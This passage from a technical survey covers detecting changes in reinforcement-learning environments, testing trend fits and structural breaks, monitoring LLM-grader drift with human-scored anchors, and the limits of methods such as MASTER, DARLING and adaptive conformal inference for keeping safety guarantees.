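Greenberg and Mannor's method needs a reward at every step. According to *Position* (2026), which argues that deployed systems should keep learning, rewards may be sparse, delayed or impossible to observe once a system is in use. *Bayesian Online Non-Stationary Detection for Robust Reinforcement Learning* uses a substitute for the reward, computed from states and actions alone. In simulated control tasks, a Bayesian detector found a range of changes using either this substitute or the expected reward.

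A change can also take a long time to show up in the rewards. *The Informational Cost of Agency* (2026) compared two ways of detecting a change in 168 trials. One used a measure of how an agent interacts with its environment, and the other was a simple rule that raised an alarm when the reward moved three standard deviations from normal. The median delay was 42 observation windows for the interaction measure and 184 for the reward rule. The reward rule did not use Greenberg and Mannor's weighting, so the gap may be smaller with a better test of the rewards.

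### Testing whether a smooth trend fits

Greenberg and Mannor assume that nothing changes before the break. SPIN allows performance to follow a smooth trend, and that ordinary drift would eventually set off Greenberg and Mannor's alarm. The operator can avoid this by subtracting the trend's forecast from each new return and monitoring the errors, but only if the trend fits. SPIN has no built-in test of the fit, and in a later post Chandak and colleagues list as an open question whether goodness-of-fit tests could warn users when it is bad.

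The most direct check compares each forecast with the return that follows. In the earlier example, a candidate averages 8 per episode for 100 episodes and then drops to 3, with a standard deviation of 2. A straight line forecasts 8 for the next episode, so the error averages −5, or about 2.5 standard deviations. This evidence fades if the operator refits the line after every episode. After seven bad episodes the line forecasts 6.66, and after 39 it forecasts 2.45, so the errors have become slightly positive. Keeping the old forecast for a while, or adding up the errors as CUSUM does, preserves the evidence of the break.

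If the operator knows when a change may have happened, such as the day a clinic replaced its glucose sensors, a Chow test can show whether the trend broke there. It fits the trend once to all $n$ episodes and once to each side of the date, then compares the sums of squared errors:

$$F = \frac{(S - S_1 - S_2)/p}{(S_1 + S_2)/(n - 2p)}$$

$S$ is the sum for the whole record, $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the sums for the two parts, and $p$ is the number of coefficients in the trend. If there was no break, splitting the record barely reduces the errors and $F$ is around 1. For a horizontal line and 100 episodes, values of $F$ above about 3.9 are significant at the 5% level. If the last three of the 100 episodes come after the drop from 8 to 3, $F$ is about 19.

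Boldea and Hall (2025), in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*, warn that a significant result when testing for a break at one date may come from a break at another. The date of the break is usually unknown anyway. The standard solution, which Donald Andrews analyzed in 1993, is to calculate the statistic for every permissible date and take the largest value. Because the largest of many values is often high by chance, the threshold for significance in this example rises from 3.9 to just under 9.

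These tests need enough data on both sides of a break, so they usually exclude the first and last 15% of the record, but a safety test depends most on those last episodes. When only three episodes follow the drop, $F$ at the latest date the test allows is about 3.6, far below the threshold. $F$ crosses the threshold only after the sixth bad episode, when CUSUM would already have raised an alarm. Repeating the test after every episode would also make false alarms accumulate again. Break tests are therefore better suited to checking the reference record than to raising alarms.

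A record may contain several breaks. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron's method first tests for no breaks against at least one, then for one against two, and so on until a test finds no further break. Boldea and Hall recommend looking for at most five breaks and using a 1% significance level for each test, which keeps the overall risk of a false finding at or below 5%.

They also recommend calculating the thresholds with a wild bootstrap, the method SPIN uses for its intervals. The bootstrap starts from a trend fitted without a break and recalculates the test statistic, typically 400 or 1,000 times. The resulting thresholds allow for unequal noise. This matters for importance sampling, where a single estimate of 16 among many of 0.22 can otherwise look like a break.

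Correlated noise is harder to deal with. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* cites simulations in which the chance of detecting a break fell towards zero as the jump grew. The test estimates the noise from a model fitted without a break, so a large jump looks like very strong, persistent noise. Boldea and Hall still advise estimating the noise this way for a closely related test, because the alternative causes too many false alarms in small samples. An operator who is more worried about missing a large jump than about false alarms might reasonably run both versions of the test.

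### How a flexible curve hides a jump

A trend with more basis functions can fit a jump more closely. Suppose the candidate's performance drops from 8 to 3 halfway through 100 episodes, again with a standard deviation of 2. The table shows the effect of adding half-frequency cosines to a constant. The last column gives the expected Chow statistic for a jump in level at the correct date, with the cosines kept the same before and after it.

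| Cosines | Standard deviation of the errors | Chow statistic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.20 | 157 |
| 1 | 2.28 | 31 |
| 4 | 2.15 | 16 |
| 10 | 2.06 | 7 |

With four cosines, the errors are only 7% larger than the noise. An estimate of the noise from 100 episodes is uncertain by about the same amount, so a test of the overall fit would not reveal the problem. A Chow test at the right date still detects the jump, even with ten cosines. A test that must search for the date has a higher threshold and would often miss the jump.

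This makes it dangerous to add basis functions until the errors look acceptable. The curve then passes the goodness-of-fit test because it has turned the jump into a steep but smooth slope, and the forecast can overshoot as described earlier. It is better to include a step function in the comparison. A single step at the right date reduces the standard deviation to 2.00, slightly lower than ten cosines achieve, so any criterion that penalizes extra coefficients would favor the step.

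### Monitoring the difference as well as the level

Even a perfect detector of changes in the candidate's returns would not show whether the guarantee still holds, because the guarantee depends on how the candidate compares with the safe policy. A change that lowers both policies' returns equally doesn't affect that comparison. But if the candidate steadily earns 8 while the safe policy improves from 5 to 10, the guarantee is broken without any change in the candidate's returns.

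Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu (2026), in *Deciding When to Decide*, make the same argument about decisions such as where to draw the boundary between two police districts. If demand grows equally everywhere, a test for changes in demand raises an alarm although the old boundary is still the best one. If demand moves from one area to another, a different boundary may be better. Zheng and colleagues therefore test how much worse the current decision is than the best alternative:

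$$\Delta = \text{expected cost of the current decision} - \text{lowest achievable expected cost}$$

The method raises an alarm only if the data show that $\Delta$ exceeds a tolerance the user chooses. It uses one half of the recent data to find the best alternative and the other half to estimate that alternative's advantage, for the same reason that SPIN splits its data. A sequential version repeats this on a moving window. In the paper's experiments, it separated harmful from harmless changes more reliably than tests that ignored the decision.

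The method is designed for optimization problems with a known form of cost function, but its principle also applies to reinforcement learning. The guarantee already specifies the safe policy as the alternative, so the quantity to monitor is the candidate policy's return minus the safe policy's.

Only one policy can run at a time, so one solution is to alternate the two policies and compare neighboring episodes. Each difference then contains the noise of two episodes. For the drop from 8 to 3, the delay formula gives a delay of about four pairs, or nine episodes, compared with two episodes for the candidate's returns alone. Importance sampling can estimate both returns from the same episode, but the weights make the estimates heavy-tailed again.

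Monitoring the level is still worthwhile because it is faster and reveals emergencies that affect both policies equally, which the guarantee does not protect against.

Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) show in *Blind to What They Can Fix* how many needless alarms a general detector can raise. They froze programs that AI models had written for tasks such as playing arcade games and managing a computing service, then changed the environment. They counted a program as failing if it kept less than half of its original performance. The table shows results for programs by the study's main AI model in three of the five tasks.

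| Task | Failures missed: simple rule | Failures missed: general monitor | Needless alarms: simple rule | Needless alarms: general monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest (arcade game) | 7% | 5% | 11% | 69% |
| Kangaroo (arcade game) | 9% | 18% | 0% | 58% |
| Computing service | 8% | 0% | 0% | 52% |

The simple rule raises an alarm when the number of successes in an episode falls below half its usual average. The general monitor learns the normal ranges of many recorded variables and raises an alarm when they change. An alarm counts as needless if the program still worked after the change. The comparison favors the simple rule somewhat, because its threshold is close to the definition of failure. Still, the general monitor's alarms are a poor guide to whether anyone needs to act.

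The programs' built-in checks missed between 52% and 89% of failures in four of the five tasks. In one of these, compiling a daily report, the program couldn't observe whether its report was correct, so the simple rule wasn't available. A monitor of returns has the same limitation wherever nobody measures the outcome.

### When the grader is what changed

In some applications, the reward is an AI model's grade of the outcome. If the provider updates that model without notice, returns can jump even though neither the policy nor its environment has changed.

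*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) addresses this problem for language models that grade other models' answers. The method keeps a fixed set of anchors, which are answers that humans have already graded. At regular intervals, the current grader scores one of them again. The monitored system cannot affect the anchors, so a lasting change in the gap between the grader's scores and the human ones must come from the grader. A betting process similar to the e-detectors described earlier tracks this gap, while a separate monitor tracks the system's scores.

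Li tested the anchor method on assistants' answers and on summaries, with 60 simulated streams for each condition. The usual practice is to run a statistical test on a moving window after every new score. In streams where nothing had changed, this raised false alarms in 75% of the answer streams and 67% of the summary streams. The anchor method raised them in about 3%, within its limit of 10%. It also detected a switch to a slightly more lenient grader in 97% of the answer streams. Page–Hinkley, a test related to CUSUM, also kept false alarms low but detected this switch in only 8%. On the summaries, the detection rates were 83% for the anchor method and 40% for Page–Hinkley.

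A stricter grader is more dangerous because it makes a healthy system look worse. When both monitors raise an alarm, Li's rule attributes the change to the grader unless the anchors' alarm comes more than a set number of items after the system's. With a margin of 300 items, the rule correctly attributed the change to a stricter grading prompt in 110 of 120 runs on answers and in every run on summaries.

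The method needs enough anchors and frequent enough checks. With 200 anchors and a check after every fifth item, it correctly identified an artificial shift in the grader in all 60 runs on answers. With 50 anchors and a check after every twentieth item, it wrongly attributed the shift to the system in 48 of the 60.

If the grader and the system get worse at about the same time, the rule flags only the grader, so the operator still has to regrade recent episodes before concluding that the policy is fine. Anchors also can't reveal a change that affects only behavior they don't contain, and a new policy may well behave in ways that no old anchor covers.

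### A monitoring procedure

The following procedure combines methods that these papers tested separately.

1. Freeze the candidate policy and record at least a few hundred reference episodes under normal conditions. Run the safe policy in a fixed share of them, so that the difference between the two can also be measured.
2. Check the record for breaks, using a Chow test for known dates and the Bai–Perron method for unknown ones. Keep only the episodes after the last break. If too few remain, collect more.
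3. If the returns drift, fit a trend with few basis functions to the earlier episodes and check its forecasts against the later ones. If the forecasts are good, subtract the trend from the rewards in all later steps.
4. Average the rewards over intervals within each episode, estimate their covariance matrix and calculate the weights.
5. Choose what to monitor: the weighted sum, the plain return, and the difference between the candidate and the safe policy. Calculate each over both a short and a long stretch of recent episodes.
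6. Choose an acceptable false alarm rate, such as 5% per 50 episodes. Resample whole episodes, or long blocks of them if neighboring episodes are correlated, and set one threshold for all the tests together.
7. Rehearse on reference episodes that played no part in steps 3 to 6. Count the false alarms, then lower the rewards artificially and measure the delay. Include a drop just large enough to erase the candidate's lead over the safe policy.
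8. Start monitoring. If a model grades the episodes, have it regrade human-scored anchors at regular intervals. After any policy update, return to step 1.
9. Raise the alarm as soon as any test crosses the threshold, and record which one did. A fall in the difference means that the guarantee may no longer hold. A fall in the return alone suggests that both policies are doing worse. If the anchors have shifted too, regrade the recent episodes before blaming the policy, but don't delay the alarm.

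## Detecting a change in transitions, rewards and values

A policy's average return can stay the same while the environment changes in ways that matter for the next update. To notice such a change, an operator has to monitor the rewards and transitions, or the values of different actions. This can take far less or far more data than monitoring returns, depending on the change. The most thorough methods also involve deliberately taking random actions, which can be dangerous.

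### Changes that the average return conceals

In the earlier two-dose example, the old policy gives a small dose on 90% of days and has an average return of 1.1. Suppose an illness reduces the return of a large dose from 2 to 0 and raises the return of a small dose from 1 to 1.22. The old policy still averages about 0.9 × 1.22 ≈ 1.1, but the new policy, which gives a large dose on 80% of days, falls from 1.8 to 0.24. An operator who monitors only the old policy's average return sees no change, although the new policy is now much worse than the old one.

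Returns also contain no information about actions that the policy never takes. Such an action may have become worse, as in earlier examples, or better. A commuter who takes the same route every day doesn't find out that a faster road has opened. *DARLING* points out that good learning algorithms make this problem worse because they try inferior actions less and less often.

### How much data each approach needs

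Monitoring the environment directly means monitoring many quantities. A small grid with 40 squares, 4 possible moves and 10 steps per episode has 1,600 average rewards, one for each combination of square, move and step, and 64,000 transition probabilities. With a separate detector for each of these 65,600 quantities, each detector needs a much lower false alarm rate to keep the combined rate at one per 1,000 episodes. This makes each detector's delay only about 2.6 times as long, according to the CUSUM delay formula given earlier.

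The table applies that formula to three changes in such an environment. The return has a standard deviation of 2, with the noise spread evenly over the ten steps, and it falls by 1 whenever a certain door fails to open.

| Change | Episodes to detect it from the return | Episodes to detect it from separate streams |
|---|---|---|
| The door opens 50% of the time instead of 90% | 345 | 35 |
| The same, but the policy uses the door in 1% of episodes | A false alarm comes first | 3,500 |
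| All ten rewards on the usual route fall by 0.2 | 14 | About 200 |

Monitoring separate streams detects a change faster when the change is in one place, because noise from the rest of the episode doesn't obscure it. When a small change affects every step, monitoring the return is faster because the effects accumulate in the return. An operator who doesn't know what kind of change to expect has good reason to monitor both.

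### Testing whether action values are constant

A third option is to test whether the optimal action-value function $Q(a,s)$ changes over time. This function is the expected discounted sum of rewards after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible from then on. The best action in each state is the one with the highest $Q$, so if $Q$ is constant over time, the best policy is too. *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2022; published in the *Annals of Statistics* in 2025) presents a test for this that uses previously collected data.

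The data follow a number of people over the same series of time points, from $T_0$ to $T$. For each possible change point $u$, Li and colleagues estimate $Q$ twice, from the data before $u$ and from the data after it. They use fitted Q-iteration, which starts from a rough guess of $Q$. For every recorded action, it adds the reward to the discounted value of the best next action under the current guess. It then fits a new $Q$ to these sums by regression, and repeats. The test statistic is

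$$\max_u \sqrt{\frac{(u-T_0)(T-u)}{(T-T_0)^2}} \times \text{average of } \big|\hat Q_{\text{before } u}(a,s) - \hat Q_{\text{after } u}(a,s)\big|,$$

where the average is over the states and actions in the data. The square root is 0.5 for a change point in the middle and 0.3 for one a tenth of the way in, so it reduces the influence of noisy estimates from short stretches. Two other versions of the test use the largest difference instead of the average.

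Li and colleagues use a multiplier bootstrap to judge whether the statistic is unusually large. For every recorded action, they calculate the error of the estimated $Q$ by adding the reward to the discounted value of the best next action and subtracting $Q$ for the action taken. They then multiply each error by a random number from a standard normal distribution, recalculate the statistic from the results, and repeat this 2,000 times. The p-value is the share of these artificial statistics that exceed the real one. SPIN's wild bootstrap is similar but needs noise that is independent between episodes. Li and colleagues' method can handle consecutive states that depend on each other because, if $Q$ is constant and correct, each error averages zero whatever happened before it.

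The test can also work with an imperfect model of $Q$ because it compares two estimates from the same model. If the environment is stationary, both estimates have the same bias, so it cancels out.

The theory requires the best action in every state to be better than the second best by some fixed margin. If the state is continuous and values are smooth, this rules out any problem in which the best action depends on the state, because two actions must have equal value where the better one changes. Li and colleagues expect that the condition can be weakened, and their method did well in a simulation where the better action depends on whether the state is positive or negative.

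To find the latest stable stretch, the method applies the test to the most recent data, such as the last 25 time points, then to the last 30, and so on until the first rejection. It then trains a new policy only on the longest stretch that passed.

A rejection doesn't prove that the environment jumped, because Li and colleagues designed the test to respond to gradual changes as well. The difference matters for SPIN, since a smooth trend can follow gradual change but not a jump. Repeating the test as data arrive might help distinguish the two. After a single jump, the estimated change point should stay fixed, but under steady drift it should keep moving forward. A rejection doesn't prove that the best policy has changed either. For example, a new fixed fee lowers every value of $Q$ but leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged.

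### Simulations and a study of medical interns

Li and colleagues first simulated 25 or 100 people over 100 time points, with a change at the midpoint in either the rewards or the transitions. The false alarm rate stayed near the intended 5%. The test detected changes more often with more people and with more data from before the change. It also detected abrupt changes more easily than gradual ones.

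They then continued the simulation to time point 300, with a new change about every 50 points, and retrained the policy every 25 points. Training on only the latest stable stretch earned much more reward than training on all the data, and did about as well as a method that knew the true change points.

Another simulation had 100 people and a change at time point 25. When the tested stretch began exactly at the change, the test too often reported a change within that stretch, although there was none. The first few states after a change still reflect the old conditions, so they look unusual under the new ones. The estimated change points therefore clustered around 30 instead of 25. This error is fairly harmless, because it discards about five usable time points but doesn't include data from before the change.

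The real data come from the 2018 Intern Health Study of doctors in their first year of training. Each week for 26 weeks, each intern had a 25% chance of receiving suggestions for physical activity from an app. The reward was the intern's average daily step count. Li and colleagues used the first 22 weeks to look for changes and train policies, and the last four to estimate how many steps each policy would produce. The table compares a policy trained on the latest stable stretch with one trained on all 22 weeks, for two discount factors.

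| Specialty | Interns | Changes found | Extra steps per day, $\gamma = 0.9$ | Extra steps per day, $\gamma = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency medicine | 141 | At least 1 | +129 | +168 |
| Pediatrics | 211 | At least 2 | −42 | −112 |
| Family practice | 125 | None | 0 | 0 |

Li and colleagues summarize the benefit as about 100 extra steps a day in some specialties. Compared with training on all the data, their method did better only in emergency medicine and did worse in pediatrics. Conditions in pediatrics seem to have changed and then returned roughly to their earlier state, so the old data the method had discarded were relevant again. Any method that discards old data can have this problem when regimes recur.

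The evidence for the gain is weak. The differences are at most about 2% of the total, and they were estimated from data collected under another policy rather than by sending interns messages from the new policies.

### MASTER and its thresholds

The test by Li and colleagues is meant for a fixed dataset. *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (Wei and Luo, 2021) presented MASTER, a method that checks for changes during learning and needs no advance information about how often or how much the environment changes.

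MASTER runs an existing learning algorithm with a proven performance bound for environments that barely change. At every step, this algorithm produces an optimistic forecast of the best achievable reward. If nothing changes, the forecast should not be too low, and actual rewards should fall short of it by no more than a known margin that shrinks over time. MASTER infers a change when the results violate these conditions, and then restarts from scratch.

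The run consists of blocks that double in length. Within each block, MASTER starts fresh copies of the algorithm at random times and for various durations. These copies explore again, so they can discover that a neglected action has improved. Two tests look for violations:

- If a fresh copy earns much more than the lowest forecast so far in the block, something has probably improved.
- If average rewards since the start of the block are far below the forecasts, something has probably become worse.

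In Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, the main criticism is that these alarms cannot sound in a run of practical length. The test for a decline requires a gap between forecasts and rewards of at least

$$\frac{18\,(\log_2 T + 1)\,\ln(T/\delta)}{\sqrt{t}},$$

where $T$ is the length of the whole run, $t$ the time since the block began and $\delta$ a probability below 1. Rewards and forecasts lie between 0 and 1, so the gap can never exceed 1. In a run of a million steps, however, the threshold is at least 5.2. For the test for an improvement it is three times as high.

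They calculate that a run needs at least 1.24 billion steps before both tests can raise an alarm, and 143 billion in the simplest bandit problem, with two arms. The same formulas imply that the test for a decline can raise one after about 80 million steps. *DARLING*, a later paper by the same three researchers, puts the minimum for MDPs with a finite number of states at $1.4 \times 10^{19}$ episodes, which would take over 440,000 years at a million episodes per second.

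MASTER's bound on dynamic regret is also uninformative for runs shorter than $4 \times 10^{14}$ steps. Gerogiannis and colleagues show that the bound exceeds $T$ in these runs, but with rewards between 0 and 1, no method can lose more than $T$ in $T$ steps. Without working alarms, MASTER effectively restarts at random. In simulated bandit problems with abrupt changes, methods that used standard change detectors consistently did better than MASTER.

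*DARLING* also reports an error in MASTER's proof. The proof assumes that, given that the block is still running, each fresh copy starts independently with a known probability. But whether the block is still running depends on which copies have started, because they affect the alarms that end it. Gerogiannis and colleagues therefore consider the regret bound invalid and doubt that there is an easy fix.

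This objection is less convincing than the one about thresholds. Whether a block is still running depends only on earlier tosses, so the next toss should keep its original probability. The proof also conditions on the forecast at the moment of the toss, which could be a bigger problem. The bound may therefore still need a better proof, although that would not make the alarms sound any sooner.

### How DARLING looks for changes

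Other researchers had already monitored the environment more directly. In 2021, Alegre and colleagues applied a CUSUM-type statistic to the predictions of learned models of the environment. In 2023, Alami and colleagues restarted a learning algorithm whenever a Bayesian detector found a change in the transitions.

*DARLING* does not require a model of the environment. It adds a detector to any learning algorithm designed for fixed environments:

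1. In ordinary episodes, the learning algorithm chooses the actions and learns from the results.
2. At regular intervals there is a probing episode, in which all actions are random. The learning algorithm doesn't see these data.
3. For every state, action and step in a probing episode, DARLING adds the reward to a stream for that combination. It also keeps a stream for each possible next state, and adds a 1 if the agent reached that state and a 0 otherwise.
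4. Each time a stream grows, a detector tests every way of splitting it into an earlier and a later part. It measures how much better two separate averages fit the data than a single one.
5. If the improvement exceeds a threshold in any stream, DARLING discards everything at the end of the episode, including the streams, and starts again.

Suppose an action led to a certain state in 18 of its first 20 appearances in probing episodes, but in only 4 of the next 20. The detector's statistic is then 11.02. This narrowly exceeds 10.94, the threshold in the paper's experiments for a stream of 40 observations, so the detector raises an alarm.

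An algorithm can't keep a stream for each state when an environment has infinitely many. DARLING has a version for such environments when rewards and transitions depend linearly on $d$ known features. It first uses some episodes to find $d$ frequently visited state-action pairs that together reveal any change in the linear model, then monitors only those pairs.

### The unavoidable cost of relearning

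*DARLING* also gives a lower bound on the loss that changes cause. With $S$ states, $A$ actions, $H$ steps per episode, $T$ episodes and $N$ changes, every method has a dynamic regret of at least order

$$\sqrt{SAH^3NT}$$

in some environment. The formula comes from the cost of relearning. The changes divide the run into stretches of about $T/N$ episodes, and learning a new environment costs at least order $\sqrt{SAH^3T/N}$ in each stretch. Adding up $N$ of these costs gives the bound. In the proof, one action deep in a tree of choices is slightly better than the others, and each change can move this advantage to a different action, so the agent has to search again.

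If a change comes every $L$ episodes, the average loss per episode is around $\sqrt{SAH^3/L}$, and a longer run doesn't reduce it. With $S = 10$ states, $A = 2$ actions, $H = 5$ steps per episode and a change every $L = 10{,}000$ episodes, the average loss, ignoring constants, is 0.5 per episode out of a maximum reward of 5.

For a finite number of states, DARLING matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, under two conditions. The first is that an agent taking random actions must have at least some minimum probability of being in each state at every step. Taken literally, this fails at the first step, where the agent can only be in its starting state, so the condition presumably applies only to states the agent can reach at all. The minimum probability can be tiny. If reaching a state takes 20 correct choices between two actions, random actions reach it about once in a million episodes.

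The second condition is that changes must be far enough apart for the probing episodes to gather enough data before and after each one. This is a severe restriction. For a run of 50,000 episodes in one of the paper's test environments, a "combination lock" with 10 states, 2 actions and 5 steps, the theorem's formula prescribes one probing episode every 5,236 episodes. The proof requires about 2,900 probing episodes before the first change, even if every state occurs in 10% of them, the most that ten states can share equally, and 20 observations on each side of a change are enough. Those would take 15 million episodes, or 300 times the length of the run. By the same formulas, a run would have to last around a trillion episodes before the theorem covered even one change.

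DARLING's guarantee therefore has much the same weakness as MASTER's. It grows at the right rate as runs get longer, but it doesn't cover runs of realistic length.

### DARLING's experiments

Gerogiannis and colleagues tested DARLING in ten simulated environments, five with a finite number of states and five linear ones, for 50,000 episodes each. In some tests the changes were abrupt and came at random times, averaging up to 659 per run. In others they were gradual. DARLING earned the highest total reward in every test with abrupt changes and also did well under gradual change. The researchers note that almost all of these tests violated the conditions of the theorems.

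It isn't clear that DARLING's lead comes from detecting changes. According to the paper, the experiments set the probing frequency by the theorem's formula. For the combination lock, this allows ten probing episodes in the whole run, so no stream can contain more than ten observations. With the paper's threshold, an alarm needs at least 14 observations, even if the result changes from always 1 to always 0. If the experiments followed the formula as printed, the alarm could never have sounded in this environment, and DARLING's lead there must have come from the learning algorithm it uses. Testing that algorithm on its own would have settled the question, but the main comparison doesn't include such a test.

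The tests also provide more evidence about changes in rewards than about changes in transitions. In four of the five environments with a finite number of states, the abrupt changes affected only the rewards, for example by swapping the values of two goals.

### The safety cost of random actions

A random episode loses a little reward in a simulated grid, but a day of random insulin doses could kill a patient. The regret bound treats both as lost return, so it can look good even if every probing episode causes serious harm.

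Probing episodes also conflict with a guarantee such as SPIN's. A probing episode on a fixed schedule runs a policy that is almost certainly worse than the safe one, so the guarantee fails for that day. Probing less often reduces the total harm but not the harm on each probing day, and it delays detection. If one probing day in 40 produced an observation of a particular state and action, collecting 20 observations would take 800 days of random dosing before the change and another 800 after it.

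Whether random actions are acceptable depends on how much harm they could do. In the Intern Health Study, the app randomly chose whether to send a message, which carries little risk. A clinic could vary insulin doses at random within a range that doctors consider safe, but it would then learn nothing about doses outside that range.

A safety guarantee only compares a candidate policy with the safe policy, so it needs less information than DARLING collects. Changes in states and actions that neither policy uses don't affect this comparison. The operator can therefore replace random episodes with occasional episodes of the safe policy and monitor the rewards and transitions under both policies. This avoids the poor results of acting at random, but the operator will not notice if an action that neither policy takes has become the best one.

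## What can still be guaranteed when jumps are possible

Even the best detector raises an alarm only after the first bad episode, and no forecast can predict a jump that the data show no sign of. A guarantee that allows for jumps must therefore be weaker than SPIN's or rest on a different assumption. The table compares four approaches.

| Approach | Promise | Assumption | First episodes after a jump |
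|---|---|---|---|
| Counting jumps as errors | The new policy is no worse than the safe one in the next few episodes, with a somewhat lower probability | Harmful jumps are rare, at a known rate | No protection |
| Adaptive conformal inference | Limits on the return are wrong in about 5% of episodes in the long run | None about the environment | Errors can come one after another |
| Robust methods | The new policy is no worse in any environment in a chosen set | The new environment is in the set | Full protection |
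| Runtime shields | Each permitted action is safe with a chosen probability | The shield's model is still accurate | Protection only if the jump didn't affect the model's accuracy |

### Counting jumps as errors

The simplest option keeps SPIN's method and adds the chance of a jump to the error rate. Suppose the safety test has an error rate of at most $\alpha$ when nothing jumps, and harmful jumps (those that make the new policy worse than the safe one) have a probability of at most $h$ per episode. Then

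$$\Pr(\text{the returned policy is worse in episode } k+\delta) \le \alpha + 1 - (1-h)^{\delta}.$$

The proof takes one line, because a failure requires either an error in the test or a jump. A shorter horizon $\delta$ makes a jump less likely, as in the earlier calculation with a 1% jump rate.

The formula covers only jumps after the last recorded episode. A jump may also have happened shortly before the test without yet triggering an alarm. Suppose harmful jumps occur in 0.1% of episodes and lower the return by 1. In the earlier example, CUSUM takes an average of 31 episodes to detect a drop of this size, so there is about a 3% chance that the record contains an undetected jump. Jumps during a horizon of four episodes add 0.4%. If the operator wants a total error rate of 5%, less than 2% is left for the test itself. CUSUM detects drops of 5 within two or three episodes, so for these, undetected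 and future jumps together add less than 1%.

This guarantee gives no protection after a harmful jump. The bad episodes that follow count among the failures it permits, and they come in a row. In the example with drops of 1, about 3% of all episodes would go wrong, but in stretches that average 31 episodes.

### A promise about the long-run average

Conformal prediction uses past forecast errors to put limits around a new forecast. To get a lower limit for tomorrow's return that is wrong 5% of the time, the operator finds the shortfall that only 5% of past forecasts exceeded and subtracts it from tomorrow's forecast. This works if past and future errors are exchangeable, but a jump violates that condition.

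Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, removed the condition by adjusting the error rate after each result:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the error rate the operator wants, $\alpha_t$ is the rate used to calculate the limit for episode $t$, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the return fell below that limit and 0 otherwise. The step size $\gamma$ is not the discount factor from earlier sections. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.005$, an error lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.00475 and makes the next limit more cautious. An episode without an error raises it by 0.00025, so it takes 19 episodes without one to offset a single error.

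If $\alpha_t$ falls below zero, the method sets the limit to minus infinity, so the next episode can't produce an error. If $\alpha_t$ rises above 1, an error is certain. The rate therefore never leaves the range from $-\gamma$ to $1+\gamma$. Adding up all the updates over $T$ episodes gives

$$\text{number of errors} = \alpha T + \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma},$$

and dividing by $T$ leads to the theorem:

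$$\left|\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha\,\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\, 1-\alpha_1) + \gamma}{\gamma T}$$

This guarantee holds for every possible sequence of returns, even one that an adversary chooses. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes it as a weaker one for environments that may shift abruptly and by any amount, because it concerns only the average over the whole stream.

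The bound tightens slowly. If $\alpha_1$ is also 0.05, the right-hand side is 191 divided by the number of episodes.

| Episodes | Time, at one a day | Theorem: error rate is within | Highest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 365 | 1 year | 52 points of 5% | 8.0% |
| 1,000 | 2.7 years | 19 points of 5% | 6.1% |
| 3,820 | 10.5 years | 5 points of 5% | 5.3% |
| 19,100 | 52 years | 1 point of 5% | 5.1% |

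The last column is much better than the theorem implies, because most of the 191 allows for too few errors, which is harmless. Since $\alpha_{T+1}$ can't fall below $-0.005$, the formula for the number of errors implies that they can exceed 5% of the episodes by at most 11.

However, all 11 errors can come in a row. Starting from 0.05, it takes 11 consecutive errors to push $\alpha_t$ below zero. If 209 episodes without an error follow, $\alpha_t$ is back at 0.05 and the error rate over the 220 episodes is exactly 5%. With one episode per day, a patient could have 11 bad days in a row every seven months and the guarantee would still hold.

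A long calm period makes this worse. After 600 episodes without an error, $\alpha_t$ has risen to 0.2, and a jump could then cause up to 43 errors in a row. The run would usually be shorter in practice, because some returns would still be above the limit and the recent errors enter the record from which the method calculates the next limits. In the earlier example, where returns drop from 8 to 3 with a standard deviation of 2, the 5% limit before the drop is 4.7, and a return falls below it about 80% of the time afterwards.

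A larger step size shortens these runs of errors. With $\gamma = 0.05$ and a starting rate of 0.05, at most two errors can come in a row, but the limit is then infinite, and so useless, for the next 18 episodes. In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), Gibbs and Candès later proposed a method that adjusts the step size as data arrive.

The guarantee also differs from SPIN's in that it covers the running policy's actual returns, not whether another policy would have done better. This is because the method has to observe after every episode whether it made an error, and an operator sees only the return of the policy that ran. Useless limits can still meet the guarantee. For example, a limit of minus infinity in 95% of episodes and plus infinity in the rest has an error rate of exactly 5%.

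### Protection against every environment in a set

A robust method protects against jumps without having to detect them. The operator chooses a set $\mathcal{U}$ of environments that might occur, and the method accepts a policy $\pi$ only if

$$\rho(\pi, M) \ge \rho(\pi^{\text{safe}}, M) \quad \text{for every } M \text{ in } \mathcal{U}.$$

A robust method's guarantee covers a set of possible environments. It holds from the first episode if the environment jumps from one member of the set to another, but there is no guarantee if the environment jumps out of the set. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, notes that robust methods typically assume that someone can specify the set in advance and that it remains valid.

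The earlier two-dose example shows the drawback of this. The new policy gives large doses much more often than the old one, so it is better exactly when a large dose returns more than the small dose's return of 1. If the set only includes environments where the large dose returns between 1.2 and 2, the new policy passes. If the set also includes an illness that reduces this return to 0, the new policy fails, and the patient stays on the old one.

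With the robust choice, the patient loses 0.7 on every healthy day compared with the new policy. Suppose the illness occurs once in 1,000 days and the operator takes ten days to notice it. Compared with the robust choice, the new policy would have lost 7 over those ten days and gained 693 over the other 990. The robust choice therefore gives a lower total return, and it makes sense only if a large dose during the illness could do harm that no later gain can make up for.

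Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *BAPR*, try to reduce the performance lost to caution in calm periods by varying how cautious the agent is. Their method trains several estimates of each action's value and scores the action by their average minus a multiple of their standard deviation. A Bayesian change detector monitors the rewards and value estimates and raises that multiple after a surprise.

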